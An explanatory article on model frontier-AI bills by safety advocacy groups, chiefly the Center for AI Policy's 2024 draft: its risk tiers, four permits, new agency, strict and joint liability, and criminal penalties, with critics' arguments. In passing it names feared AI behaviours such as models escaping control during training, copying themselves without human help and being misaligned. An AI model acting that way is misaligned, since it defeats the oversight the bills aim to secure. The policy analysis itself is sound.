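# Model frontier AI bills written by AI safety advocacy groups

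## What a model bill is and why AI safety groups began to write them

A model bill is a complete draft statute that an outside group publishes for legislators to use. It has no legal standing until a legislator introduces it. Some advocacy groups that worry about catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence, such as engineered pandemics or systems that escape human control, have written model bills for frontier models. These are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The best-known bills are two drafts by the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), an advocacy group in Washington. The Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 proposed permits and a new federal agency, and the Responsible AI Act of 2025 is a rewritten version of it.

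Frameworks and discussion drafts also circulate in Congress. A framework lists what a law should do, often in a page or two. A discussion draft is bill text that members of Congress release for comment before they introduce it. A model bill is as detailed as a discussion draft but lacks a member's backing. Its writers have to decide questions that a framework can leave open, including which companies the law covers, who may order a model off the market and how a company can appeal.

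### From draft to law

Anyone may write a federal bill, but only a member of Congress may introduce one, so an advocacy group with a finished draft still needs a sponsor. *Introducing a Senate Bill or Resolution* (Oleszek, 2023), a guide from the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, lists interest groups and private citizens among the usual sources of legislative ideas and text.

The sponsor's staff then normally take the text to their chamber's Office of the Legislative Counsel, whose attorneys turn a policy into statutory language. No rule requires members to use the office, but Oleszek describes its use as nearly universal. Outside groups cannot go there themselves; the House office's *Welcome to the Office of the Legislative Counsel* refers the public to their representatives. However, the U.S. Code's *Sec. 281* allows the House attorneys to advise on drafts that other people have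 prepared, so a model bill can reach them through a member's office and come out in quite different words.

After a bill is introduced, it goes to a committee. Committees receive far more bills than they can pursue, and the chair decides which ones get attention, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2020). A committee may hold a hearing, but the decisive step is the markup, where members vote on amendments and then on whether to send the bill to the full chamber. In the Senate, ending debate usually takes 60 votes. Both chambers must pass identical text, and the president then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. Most proposals stop early in this process. Between 1973 and 2018, the House passed an average of 13.8 percent of the measures its members introduced, according to the Congressional Research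 Service's *Introducing a House Bill or Resolution*, a figure that includes resolutions that could never have become law.

### The four tools

*Licensing* means that a developer needs a government permit before it trains or releases a model. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, describes a full version in which the government licenses the specialized hardware, the creation of frontier systems and their release. The appeal of licensing is that the government can act before a model does harm, since nobody can recall a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) once a developer publishes them. In *On the Gladstone Report* (2024), a review of a plan that the State Department had commissioned, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz gave what he considered the best counterarguments: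 governments tend to regulate badly, rules grow in ways their drafters never wanted, and large companies learn to exploit the system. He still preferred licensing to nothing, though with a much higher threshold for which models it covered.

*Audits* are outside checks on a developer's safety work. Some AI companies already hire evaluators, but because they do so voluntarily, the evaluators have little bargaining power. CAIP complained that companies often gave evaluators too little time and a preview version of a model rather than the one customers would get. A legal duty to pass an audit would give auditors more bargaining power, but it leaves open who chooses and pays them, and whether a government office can reject a weak audit.

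*Liability* rules determine who pays after something has gone wrong. Under strict liability, a company pays for harm even if nobody proves that it was careless. Joint and several liability lets an injured party recover the whole loss from any one of several responsible parties. If a court finds a developer and a small software firm jointly responsible for a $500 million loss, and the small firm has $5 million, the victims can collect the rest from the developer. A private right of action lets injured people sue under the statute without waiting for the government. CAIP argued that regulators will never know as much about a model as the company that built it, so the company needs a financial reason to act on what it knows. That financial reason is weaker when the possible damage exceeds everything the company owns.

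*Emergency powers* allow officials to order a developer to stop at once. Existing law offers only partial substitutes. Bullock and colleagues pointed to economic sanctions and a section of the Communications Act of 1934 that might permit the government to shut down computers in a national emergency, though they thought officials unlikely to use it for AI. CAIP argued that without rules agreed in advance, officials facing a crisis might hesitate or overreact, for example by nationalizing the industry over a marginal threat. Emergency powers could also be abused, and even Mowshowitz, who wanted the government to have such a power, wrote that proposals of this kind should always make people nervous.

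### Compute thresholds

A statute that uses any of these tools must define which models it covers. The most common method is a compute threshold, a legal cut-off based on the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, compares compute to the number of times the beads move on an abacus. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, while California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set theirs at 10^26.

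The American threshold is ten times the European one. The research group Epoch AI put the training compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. That is 2.1 times the European threshold but only 21 percent of the American one, so the European rules would cover a model of that size and the state laws would not. A developer that used five times as much compute would reach 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP, just above the American threshold.

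A compute threshold lets a company estimate before training whether the law will apply, but a fixed threshold becomes less accurate over time. As hardware gets cheaper, more models cross it. Sexton reports that by June 2025 at least 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP, compared with a handful believed to be above 10^26. Meanwhile, better algorithms let developers reach a given level of ability with less compute, so a dangerous model may stay under a limit that once would have covered it. Sexton proposes letting officials adjust the threshold and designate models by what they can do, both of which the European law already allows. This makes the law more accurate but also gives officials more discretion, and the drafters of model bills had to decide how much discretion they wanted.

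### Washington in 2023 and early 2024

Members of Congress proposed ways to regulate frontier AI before they had bill text. On September 8, 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, announced a one-page framework, published by Blumenthal's office. Under it, companies developing "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as GPT-4, would have to register with an independent oversight body. To get a license, a company would have to manage risks, test its models before deployment and report incidents, and the body could audit applicants. The senators also wanted private rights of action and a clarification that Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, does not cover AI.

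By the autumn of 2023, two senior senators had backed licensing, audits and liability. Their one-page framework had no compute threshold, schedule of penalties or emergency powers. Blumenthal said he hoped for a detailed legislative proposal by the end of that year (Inside Privacy, *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation*, 2023), but the senators did not turn the framework into a bill by then. Their later Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act was narrower and focused on testing.

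Gladstone AI, a company founded by the brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris, wrote a much longer plan, the 284-page *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024). The work began in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, according to VentureBeat's *Action plan long in the making provides policy guidelines*. Harris, Harris and Beall spoke with more than 200 people in governments, AI companies and safety organizations. The State Department commissioned the plan, but it carries a notice that its views are the authors' own.

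Harris and colleagues divided their recommendations into five "lines of effort". Four cover interim safeguards, government preparedness, safety research and international agreements. In Line of Effort 4, the part for Congress, they recommended a Frontier AI Systems Administration with the power to write rules and issue licenses, along with civil and criminal liability and emergency powers for fast-moving incidents.

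The plan's numbers drew the most criticism. Its sample scheme put training runs above 10^25 FLOP in a top tier deemed too risky to develop for the time being. GPT-4 was already in that range. Mowshowitz, who agreed with the general structure, called this unreasonable and said 10^27 was the lowest realistic point for an outright prohibition. A member of the Gladstone team replied that all the thresholds were illustrations, not recommendations. Mowshowitz accepted the correction but warned that readers would treat the figures as a proposal anyway. A statute, unlike a plan, has to set a number or name the official who will.

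The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) took on that job. In *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), a web page dated March 11, CAIP wrote that its model legislation "corresponds to Line of Effort 4" and invited congressional offices to use part or all of it. The formal release followed on April 9. CAIP's *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) names the proposed agency the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, which is Gladstone's name with one abbreviation spelled out.

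### The Center for AI Policy and its case for Congress

CAIP began in June 2023 with four volunteers, none of whom had worked in politics. *Introducing the Center for AI Policy (& we're hiring!)* (Larsen, 2023) announced the group that August. Thomas Larsen, its first chief executive, said it aimed to build a "stop button for AI" inside the US government, and that it had already proposed legislation for a federal authority with hardware monitoring, licensing and strict liability. The group believed that governments would probably have to prevent unsafe AI development for several years, and would first need to know where the computing power was. Larsen wrote that other organizations were developing ideas and gaining influence to use later, while CAIP meant to write legislative text and lobby for it immediately. Jason Green-Lowe, a former product-safety litigator who joined as legislative director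 and later ran CAIP, did much of the drafting.

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) registered as a 501(c)(4), the tax-code category for "social welfare" nonprofits. Such an organization may lobby for its cause without a set limit and may do some election work, as long as election work is not its main activity. A 501(c)(3) charity faces limits on lobbying and may not endorse candidates. CAIP endorsed two congressional candidates. Donors to a 501(c)(4) generally cannot deduct their gifts from their taxes, however, and charitable foundations can give such groups only limited sums. CAIP relied mainly on individual donors, took no money from companies that build AI, and ran out of money in 2025.

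It also filed comments with federal agencies, but it sought binding rules only from Congress. Its leaders thought that only Congress could reliably overrule companies worth billions of dollars and make rules that would last. A new president can cancel an executive order, as happened to President Biden's AI order of October 2023, whereas Congress seldom repeals its own laws. Biden's order used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, to make developers report on their training runs and safety tests. Bullock and colleagues also saw a need for Congress to act, concluding that a complete licensing regime would go beyond such existing powers and require new legislation.

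CAIP distrusted voluntary commitments because a single company that refused to make them, or quietly broke them, could still release a dangerous model. It accused OpenAI, for example, of abandoning a promise to devote 20 percent of its computing power to safety research. CAIP objected to state laws because Congress could override them with a federal statute and because states were outmatched by AI companies. Meta alone spent $24 million on lobbying in 2024, by CAIP's figures, while the entire civil division of California's Department of Justice cost $20 million.

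Timing was another reason to write a model bill. In the spring of 2023, when prominent researchers and executives were warning Congress about AI, the safety movement had no bill to offer worried legislators. CAIP wanted one ready for the next such moment, and accepted that Congress might do nothing for years before then.

In hindsight, the weakest part of this case is its dismissal of the states. By May 2026, Sexton notes, California and New York regulated frontier model developers and the federal government did not. The fear of preemption was more justified, since Congress could still override both laws with a single act.

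### How to tell whether a draft had influence

An outside group cannot introduce its own bill, so its success depends largely on what others take from its draft. Documented influence means evidence that a draft shaped a bill: a sponsor acknowledges it, an office accepts the group's edits, or distinctive passages reappear word for word. A resemblance is weaker because it means only that a model bill and a later bill contain the same provision.

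Proposals in this field often resemble each other because many people were proposing the same things. Hawley and Blumenthal asked for licensing seven months before CAIP released its draft. The Future of Life Institute, another AI safety group, also called for joint and several liability in its *Vision into Action*. A senator who adopted that rule could have taken it from either group or from a tort law textbook, since it is an old doctrine. The matching agency names in the Gladstone plan and the CAIP draft make contact between the two groups very likely, and CAIP acknowledged the connection. But either group could have borrowed from the other, because CAIP was proposing a licensing authority by August 2023, while Gladstone was still consulting safety organizations.

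Better evidence is hard to get. Communications with the legislative counsel in both chambers are confidential, and the House Office of the Legislative Counsel treats them as subject to attorney–client privilege. Redrafting also removes wording that would identify its source. Advocates have reasons to keep quiet too. CAIP said that three congressional offices had accepted its edits to their bills, but would not name them because doing so would break the norms of Washington. A House member can introduce a bill "by request" of an outside group, which would leave a public trace, but members who use outside text don't have to do this. The public record therefore probably understates how much advocates contributed. Outsiders cannot check an advocate's own account, which may well overstate it.

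## The 2024 draft: risk tiers, permits and a new agency

The 2024 CAIP draft divided AI systems into four levels of concern, with heavier duties at each higher level. Systems at the lowest level would have faced no new rules. For a high-concern system, a developer would have needed separate permits for the hardware, for training the model, for holding its weights and for releasing it. A new federal agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration (FAISA), would have issued these permits and written most of the standards behind them. When the Center for AI Policy announced the draft, Green-Lowe said such close supervision was needed because private AI companies lack the right incentives to deal with the risk fully, as leading developers had acknowledged.

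This section's description of the draft's clauses relies on Mowshowitz's *RTFB*, which goes through the bill section by section, quoting some provisions in full and paraphrasing others. Mowshowitz supported the general approach but disputed many of the details. He also asked his Twitter followers to read the bill, and only one, Jules Robins, did.

### Four levels of concern

| Level | How a system would enter it | What the developer would have to do |
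|---|---|---|
| Low | Less than 10^24 FLOP in the final training run | Nothing |
| Medium | At least 10^24 FLOP, without meeting the test for a higher level | Register a training plan and test the system every month |
| High | A capability that could pose major security risks, or capabilities at or very near the frontier | Obtain permits for hardware, training, weights and deployment |
| Extremely high | A definition that the agency would write within 12 months | Meet deployment requirements that the agency would write within 30 months |

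A compute threshold separated only the bottom two tiers, and the agency could later revise it. The drafters thought a medium-concern system had a small chance of acquiring a dangerous capability. If it turned out to be somewhat more powerful or harder to control than expected, it might speed up the development of bioweapons, cyberattacks or fully autonomous agents.

A system could reach the high level either by having at least one capability that might pose a major security risk or by being among the most capable systems of its time. CAIP included the second group because nobody yet fully understood the threats such systems posed. The leading model of the day would therefore have needed permits even if it had shown no dangerous ability in testing.

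Developers of medium-concern systems would have lighter duties. Before training, they would register who would do the work, where and for what purpose, and the maximum compute they would use. They would also have to submit the system's final scores on benchmarks (standard tests) chosen by the agency. Mowshowitz found this strange, since a system has no final scores before training. Once training began, developers would test the system every month. If it scored 80 percent on any benchmark listed in the bill, they would have to report the result and stop training, because the system would then count as high concern.

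For the extremely high level, the draft only listed matters for the agency to consider. These included whether the system's architecture was fundamentally safe and whether its developer had a mathematical proof that it was robustly aligned, meaning that it would reliably act as intended. The agency would also consider whether the system was inherently unable to help build weapons of mass destruction, copy itself without human help or accelerate science enough to endanger national security. Mowshowitz doubted that any system powerful enough to belong in this group could pass. He thought the clause amounted to a ban for the foreseeable future, which he accepted, but he objected that CAIP had not proposed even a provisional definition of this level. Without one, a reader could not tell whether the ban would begin just above the models of 2024 or far beyond them.

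### The four permits

A hardware permit covered a particular collection of machines, and a developer would have to apply again to expand that collection substantially. A training permit covered one system with the features described in the application. A weights permit allowed the holder to possess one set of weights. A deployment permit covered the final version of a model and a defined group of users, and a substantial change to either required a new application. A grandfather clause protected existing systems.

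Others had already proposed licensing AI at more than one stage. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a paper on managing the public safety risks of advanced models, points to licensing in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. A license to deploy a model resembles usual practice in those industries. The paper also discusses adding a license to develop models that might cause large-scale harm. It reserves licensing for the highest-risk activities, where other kinds of regulation look inadequate. CAIP's draft covered both development and deployment, and added separate permits for machines and weights.

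The agency would set rules for scoring each kind of application and decide what an applicant needed for approval, updating the rules at least once a year. It could require outside audits, penetration tests (in which hired experts try to break into a system), limits on compute, watermarks and liability insurance. If it left out one of the listed precautions, it would have to explain why. Some scoring factors would apply to every kind of application, including the company's plan for detecting and reporting incidents and its record of predicting its models' capabilities. CAIP listed the factors but left the weights and passing score to the agency.

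A panel of three human officials, called "AI Judges", would decide each application. The administrator would appoint the judges, who would be assigned to cases at random and helped by private technical evaluators. The panel would have 60 days to approve the application, reject it, attach conditions or ask for revisions, although the draft allowed for the possibility that the agency might lack the staff to keep up. A rejected applicant could go to a fixed appeals board, which could reconsider the whole case, and then to court.

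Some applicants could use a fast-track form of less than two pages. The draft's examples of eligible technologies were self-driving cars, navigation systems, recommendation engines, fraud detection, weather forecasting, tools for finding mineral deposits, economic forecasting, search engines and image generators. Other applicants would pay a fee, but the draft didn't specify amounts. It included exemptions for research and open-source projects and some support for small businesses.

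Because the draft attached permits to individual systems, a new "feature" could require a new training permit. Mowshowitz could not tell what counted as a new feature, and a company's lawyers would have faced the same uncertainty. He asked Gemini, Google's chatbot, which guessed that even a button for clearing the chat history might count, while a change that made the model faster or more efficient would not, though the efficiency gain could matter far more for safety.

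The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, later objected more broadly to regulation that targets models. Powerful AI systems now combine several models with other software and hardware, so a rule aimed at a single model misses much of what determines the risk. Carnegie preferred to regulate the company that develops the systems, which would spare it from filing a new application each time it changed a product. But a regulator that supervises only the company's general practices may never have an opportunity to stop a particular model, which was the main purpose of CAIP's permits.

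### One model, from registration to release

Suppose a company plans to train a general-purpose model in its own data center, using 5 × 10^24 FLOP. This is five times the medium-concern line and about a quarter of the estimated compute behind GPT-4. The company does not expect the model to be dangerous, so it registers a training plan and begins. In the fourth month, the model scores 83 percent on one of the listed benchmarks. The company reports the score and halts the run. The score makes the model high concern, so the company now needs all four permits to finish training and release it.

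The company first applies for a permit for the data center. The panel scores how well the company checks users' identities and protects the machines from hackers and physical theft. A well-run data center would probably have most of these measures already.

The training application is harder. The company must state the greatest capabilities it intends the model to have and explain why they would be safe. It needs a theory that predicts how the model's abilities will develop during the rest of the run, and a plan for what to do if the prediction fails, including stopping the run completely and reporting to the government. The panel also looks for a fixed compute budget and schedule, protection against the model escaping during training, a way to detect intruders, and a list of who will receive which information during the run. The company starts at a disadvantage because it earns points for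 a demonstrated ability to forecast capabilities, and it has just been surprised by its own model's capabilities.

For the weights permit, the panel considers how dangerous the weights are, whether the company can prevent their theft, whether it knows who its customers are and whether it gives access only to other permit holders. On a strict reading, the company would be holding weights without a permit even before it files, because its half-trained model became a high-concern system on the day of the test, unless the agency wrote a rule for the transition.

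Training resumes once the panels approve, and the finished model then needs a deployment permit. The company must provide evidence that the model is robustly aligned under plausible conditions. It needs plans to trace the model's use, to monitor it and shut it down, and to prevent later changes, such as plug-ins or fine-tuning (further training on new material), from making it more dangerous. It also has to keep the model out of places without adequate AI safety laws. The panel then weighs the danger that the model could speed up AI development, survive and spread on its own, or help someone carry out a catastrophic attack. If the permit covers only business customers, the company will probably have to apply again before offering the model to the public.

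The review takes up to 120 days if the company can file its first three applications together and each panel meets its deadline, with up to 60 days before training resumes and up to 60 more before release. If the company has to file all four in sequence, the total rises to 240 days, and revisions and appeals would add to that. Mowshowitz was more troubled by the uncertainty than by the delay. A company could gather expensive equipment, train a model and try to score well on every factor without knowing what would be enough for approval. The training permit reduces this risk somewhat because the company hears from the government before it has spent its whole budget, but it does not guarantee a permit to release the model.

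### Where the compute line falls

Mowshowitz thought CAIP's threshold of 10^24 FLOP was too low, as he had said of other proposals. The European threshold is ten times higher. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that crossing it creates a presumption that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk. CAIP's threshold was about a twentieth of GPT-4's estimated compute, so a law based on the 2024 draft would soon have covered many developers who were far from the frontier.

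However, crossing CAIP's line by itself required only registration and monthly testing, not a permit. Running benchmarks once a month costs little compared with a large training run, but the possibility of a sudden halt was a greater burden. A fixed score can also become a poor warning sign as ordinary models improve, so the agency would have had to replace its benchmarks regularly to avoid stopping harmless projects.

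CAIP also prepared for the opposite problem, in which more efficient training lets a dangerous model fall below even a low threshold. The draft would have let the administrator change the technical definitions by regulation, without waiting for Congress.

The adjustments would probably have mainly tightened the thresholds. Every year by September 1, the administrator would review whether the thresholds for high-concern systems were adequate, and tighten them if they were not. Mowshowitz wanted the administrator to also consider whether each threshold was still necessary. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, attacked the draft in Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI* and called its rulemaking provisions a one-way ratchet because they made rules hard to loosen. If the 10^24 threshold was too low, the agency might have had difficulty raising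 it.

Robins saw a gap in the hardware controls. Recent Google research suggested that a developer might train a frontier model on machines in many places, without assembling a large cluster that officials could monitor. Mowshowitz agreed that this would be a serious loss, but expected such training to remain inefficient and hard to scale to truly dangerous models for some time.

### How much discretion the panels would have

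A company could meet every written requirement and still be refused a permit, because the panels would also score its "resources, abilities, reputation and willingness" to carry out its plans. Mowshowitz warned that officials could use this clause to refuse Elon Musk a permit or to keep newcomers out. A new company has little reputation and usually fewer resources, so it would score lower than an established rival with an identical safety plan.

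Another reason Mowshowitz disliked the scoring system was that a regulator adding up points might let a company make up for weak protection against theft with a good reporting plan. For many of the items, he wanted definite requirements that every applicant had to meet. Chilson objected that the agency could attach arbitrary conditions to permits and halt research when a permitted model proved too competent. The drafters did want training to stop when a model exceeded its developer's predictions, because the safety plan would rest on those predictions.

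Mowshowitz also gave the best argument for discretion. He argued that companies can exploit technical rules, and that a regulator barred from considering a company's bad faith has to impose much stricter rules on everyone. Officials who can use their judgment may be able to leave responsible developers alone. He still concluded that the draft required too much trust. Robins, who was more enthusiastic, also thought the draft's success depended heavily on top officials embracing its purpose, because much of the system needed further research and rulemaking before it could work.

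Because panels were chosen at random, an administrator could not easily steer a company's application to a particular judge, although the administrator appointed all the judges. Mowshowitz worried that this made the outcome depend too much on chance. He also thought the appeals process was wrong to give companies repeated chances to win approval. Criminal courts give defendants several chances because the worst error is convicting an innocent person, but in his view the worst error here was approving a dangerous model. Robins noted that the draft partly addressed this by giving a second official legal standing to challenge an agency head who was not cautious enough.

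Events in 2026 made the fear of favoritism more concrete. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argued that the Trump administration had turned a nominally voluntary program into a licensing system by punishing companies that did not comply with its requests. It cited the administration's use of export controls against Anthropic and saw this as a threat to every future frontier model. An administration prepared to do this could also have abused a score for reputation. But the administration acted without a licensing statute, and a developer punished this way might have been better off with the written criteria, 60-day deadline and right of appeal in CAIP's draft.

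### Open weights

CAIP's draft did not prohibit developers from publishing the weights of high-concern systems, which lets anyone download, run and modify them. It instructed the agency to consider the benefits of voluntary, collaborative and transparent development, as well as the danger that nobody could withdraw a published model later found to be harmful. It also ruled out automatic decisions, so the panel would have to assess an open model against all the usual criteria.

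Mowshowitz concluded that an open-weight model would fail five of the eight deployment criteria. Its developer could not trace how people used it, keep it out of particular countries, prevent dangerous modifications or shut it down. Evidence of alignment would count for little, since anyone could remove the safeguards by fine-tuning. The weights permit was another obstacle, because the panel would ask whether the developer limited access to permit holders, and anyone can get a public download. Mowshowitz thought a developer might still be able to publish a system's source code or training data. He did not object to banning the public release of weights, which he thought followed from any reasonable set of safety criteria. His objection was that the draft's assurances obscured the ban.

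Chilson, on the other side of the debate, reached a similar conclusion. He wrote that open-source projects would somehow have to verify and track all their users and make sure each had a "legitimate, pro-social interest". In *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, Green-Lowe said it was false that the bill would make all open-source projects track their users. He pointed out that open-source applicants would pay no application fees and that regulators would have to apply the safety rules fairly to them.

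Green-Lowe was right about most projects, because low- and medium-concern models needed no permit. His reply did not solve the problem for high-concern models. A fee exemption does not help an applicant who cannot pass the review, and fair treatment would not enable a developer to shut down software running on other people's computers. The strongest open models could not have avoided the high-concern level, because any system near the frontier qualified for it.

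Opponents of such restrictions feared that they would concentrate political power. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay on the website fast.ai, argues that groups with enough money would train their own models anyway, and that others would obtain them through theft, bribery or blackmail. Only the rich and the unscrupulous would then have the most powerful technology, and they might become stronger than any state. The essay recommends supporting open-source development so that many people share the technology and its benefits.

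Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, disputed that openness deserves special treatment. He argued that open-source generative AI often makes unlawful conduct easier without really disrupting the companies that dominate the market, and that its supporters use the language of "democratization" to win exemptions. This weakens the case for a blanket exemption, but it does not show that a permit system would leave power any less concentrated. The two sides also start from different estimates of the danger. People who think a high-concern model could help kill very large numbers of people will find it hard to justify an irreversible release, while those who think such a catastrophe very unlikely will worry more about who controls the technology. Mowshowitz agreed that people who saw little risk should oppose any version of the bill.

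### Narrow-purpose models

The fast-track form was meant to keep ordinary specialized software out of the permit system. Chilson nevertheless accused CAIP of trying to govern everything from weather forecasting to weapons, and Green-Lowe answered that the bill explicitly exempted weather models. On Mowshowitz's reading, both men overstated their cases. Weather forecasting was on the fast-track list, so a developer whose system needed a permit would still have had to submit a very short form. Developers of weather models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP would normally have had no duties.

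Robins and Mowshowitz worried that the fast track was too generous, because a very powerful system trained for a narrow purpose could end up with broad abilities. Robins pointed out that a model built for economic forecasting, which was on the fast-track list, might need to forecast events across the whole world to predict supply and demand well. Mowshowitz thought that eligibility should depend mainly on what a system could do rather than its intended use. He accepted the simple form for a company adapting an existing model to recommend products, for example, but he thought image generators could do real harm.

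He was less sure that anyone could exploit the gap on a large scale, because it was unclear how far a narrow purpose would reduce the requirements. He also thought the European framework handled the problem much worse. An easy form for applicants in any industry whose work could not create new dangers would have come closer to what he wanted. The agency would then have needed some way to check applicants' claims, and a two-page form leaves little room for evidence.

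### A new agency or an existing one

The president would appoint FAISA's administrator, subject to Senate confirmation. Senior officials could not own stock in AI companies or have worked at a frontier developer in the previous three years. After leaving the agency, they could not lobby for three years and could accept only "reasonable compensation". Mowshowitz was wary of officials moving between the agency and the industry, but he wondered whether these rules were too harsh. They would have excluded many of the people with the most relevant experience from the senior jobs.

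To compete for the rest, the agency could hire faster than usual and pay 150 percent of base pay in many positions. It would also track high-performance AI hardware and report statistics to Congress every year. Chilson objected to funding the agency from the fees and fines it collected, arguing that this would give it a reason to impose them and weaken Congress's control over its budget.

Mowshowitz asked an acquaintance with long experience in political work outside AI to read the bill without knowing his opinion of it. This person called it professionally drafted and "a very good v1", but thought creating a new agency was a serious mistake. An existing department already has offices, managers and enforcement staff. The new agency, FAISA, would have had to find judges and technical evaluators, write its scoring rules and define extremely high-concern systems within a year, while its first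 permit applications were arriving.

The argument for a separate agency was that it could develop its own culture, move quickly and attract talented people who might avoid an established department. Mowshowitz regarded whether to create one as an open question. The special hiring and pay rules do not require a separate agency, since Congress could grant the same powers to an office inside an existing department.

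A later federal bill, the FRONTIER Act of 2026, would give the work to an existing department, under a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026). The official, appointed by the Secretary of Commerce, would write the rules, receive incident reports and license private bodies to assess developers. Three sets of rules would be due within 180 days. *The Frontier Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, an analysis of the bill, lists the official's many duties and criticizes how little the text provides for the office that would support them. CAIP's draft was extremely detailed by comparison, specifying even salaries and the length of the fast-track form.

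## The 2024 draft: liability, criminal penalties, emergency powers and the courts

Besides requiring permits, the 2024 CAIP draft would have made AI developers pay for harm their systems caused, set prison terms of up to 25 years for people who defied the agency, and let the government halt frontier AI work in an emergency. It would also have limited how far Congress and the courts could hold back the agency's rules. These provisions drew some of the harshest criticism in April 2024, and Mowshowitz, who defended most of the draft, conceded several of the critics' points.

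### Civil liability

The liability section gave developers a duty of care, the legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harming other people. An injured person suing for negligence normally has to prove that the company broke this duty, which is hard when the company holds most of the evidence. CAIP therefore added strict liability, which would have let victims recover damages without that proof. A company's carelessness would probably still have affected the size of an award, because the draft also allowed punitive damages, which are added to compensation to punish the defendant.

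The draft made an exception to strict liability for "bona fide error", meaning an honest mistake. The federal debt collection law has a defense of the same name, which requires a collector to show that it did not intend the violation and had reasonable procedures to prevent it. If courts read CAIP's exception the same way, a developer with a good safety program could often escape strict liability. The rule would then work much like negligence, except that the developer would have to prove that it had been careful.

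The draft also ruled out the defenses that a model was open source and that nobody could have foreseen its misalignment. Foreseeability matters in ordinary negligence cases, and AI developers could raise it often, since they struggle to predict what their models will do. Mowshowitz had little sympathy for developers who fail to foresee misalignment. But ruling out this defense is hard to reconcile with the exception for honest mistakes, because a developer would likely describe an unforeseen alignment failure as an honest mistake. A court would have had to decide which provision prevailed.

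Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI warned in a statement to the Senate that penalties for losing model weights to thieves could backfire. If developers were free to publish their weights, some might do so to avoid liability, since public weights can't be stolen. Under the open-source clause in CAIP's draft, publishing the weights would not have protected them. Arnold also suggested applying strict liability only to the largest developers or pairing it with a safe harbor, which protects companies that meet set conditions. A safe harbor would have given companies more certainty than CAIP's exception, because they could have applied for protection before anything went wrong.

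Both injured people and the government could sue. The government's right to sue, called a public right of action, is most useful when a harm affects many people but each loses too little to justify a lawsuit.

Mowshowitz supported strict liability in principle but thought CAIP had made its liability terms as tough as it could within reason. He said he was not a legal expert, suspected that the package went too far, and recommended a compromise. He also thought it normal for a model bill to include more than legislators would accept.

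### Who would pay

Suppose a hospital chain loses $200 million when an AI agent corrupts its patient records. A large developer built the model behind the agent. A small firm made the plug-in that connected the agent to the records, and an outside contractor using the agent gave it a careless instruction. A court assigns 50 percent of the blame to the developer, 30 percent to the plug-in maker and 20 percent to the contractor. The plug-in maker can pay only $10 million, and the contractor only $1 million.

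| Party | Share of the loss | Pays if each owes only its own share | Pays under joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | $100 million | $100 million | $189 million |
| Plug-in maker | $60 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Contractor | $40 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Hospital chain (uncompensated) | None | $89 million | Nothing |

Under joint and several liability, the hospital chain can collect the full $200 million from the developer. The developer can then normally demand contribution, or reimbursement from the other defendants for their shares. Here the developer is owed $100 million but recovers only $11 million, so it bears the remaining $89 million, which the hospital chain would otherwise have lost.

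The argument for this rule is that somebody has to bear the loss, and the developer can do more than the hospitals to prevent the next one, though the rule may seem unfair to a developer that caused half of the harm. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a later model bill for state legislatures, justifies strict liability partly on the ground that no victim or downstream company could absorb or insure a catastrophic loss. The rule would also affect other businesses, because a developer that might have to pay for a plug-in maker's mistakes has a reason to demand that plug-in makers carry insurance, or to refuse to work with small firms.

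Contracts can change who ultimately pays. In a one-page case for another of its model bills, the Future of Life Institute (2026) complained that developers routinely use contracts to shift liability to smaller companies that can do little to test or fix the underlying model. If the plug-in maker in the example had promised to reimburse the developer for everything, the hospitals could still collect $200 million, and the developer would still recover only $10 million from the plug-in maker. But the plug-in maker would go bankrupt even if the court had put most of the blame on the developer. The Institute for Law & AI recommended joint and several liability to Senate leaders and also asked them to consider limiting such promises.

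The exception for honest mistakes could matter more than any of these rules. If the developer qualified and the court did not find it negligent, the hospitals could collect only $11 million and would bear the remaining $189 million.

### Felonies and misdemeanors

The draft's felonies carried 10 to 25 years in prison, and its misdemeanors six months to a year, plus fines.

| Act | Level |
|---|---|
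| Ignoring an emergency order despite being able to comply | Felony |
| Training a system after the agency has refused a permit | Felony |
| Knowingly breaking the conditions of a permit | Felony |
| Knowingly making false statements in an application | Felony |
| Fraudulently promising to take safety precautions | Felony |
| Using or improving a frontier model without a permit | Misdemeanor |
| Causing a failure through recklessness about the requirements | Misdemeanor |
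| Knowingly filing an incomplete or misleading application | Misdemeanor |
| Deliberately lowering a benchmark score to reduce scrutiny | Misdemeanor |

Mowshowitz noticed that an executive whose company was refused a permit and trained the model anyway would have faced at least ten years in prison, while one who trained the same model without applying would have faced at most a year. The first executive is arguably more to blame, having defied a direct decision. But the difference would have given a company that expected a refusal a reason not to apply, and the agency would then have lost the warning that an application provides. Making it a felony to knowingly train a high-concern system without a permit would have removed this incentive.

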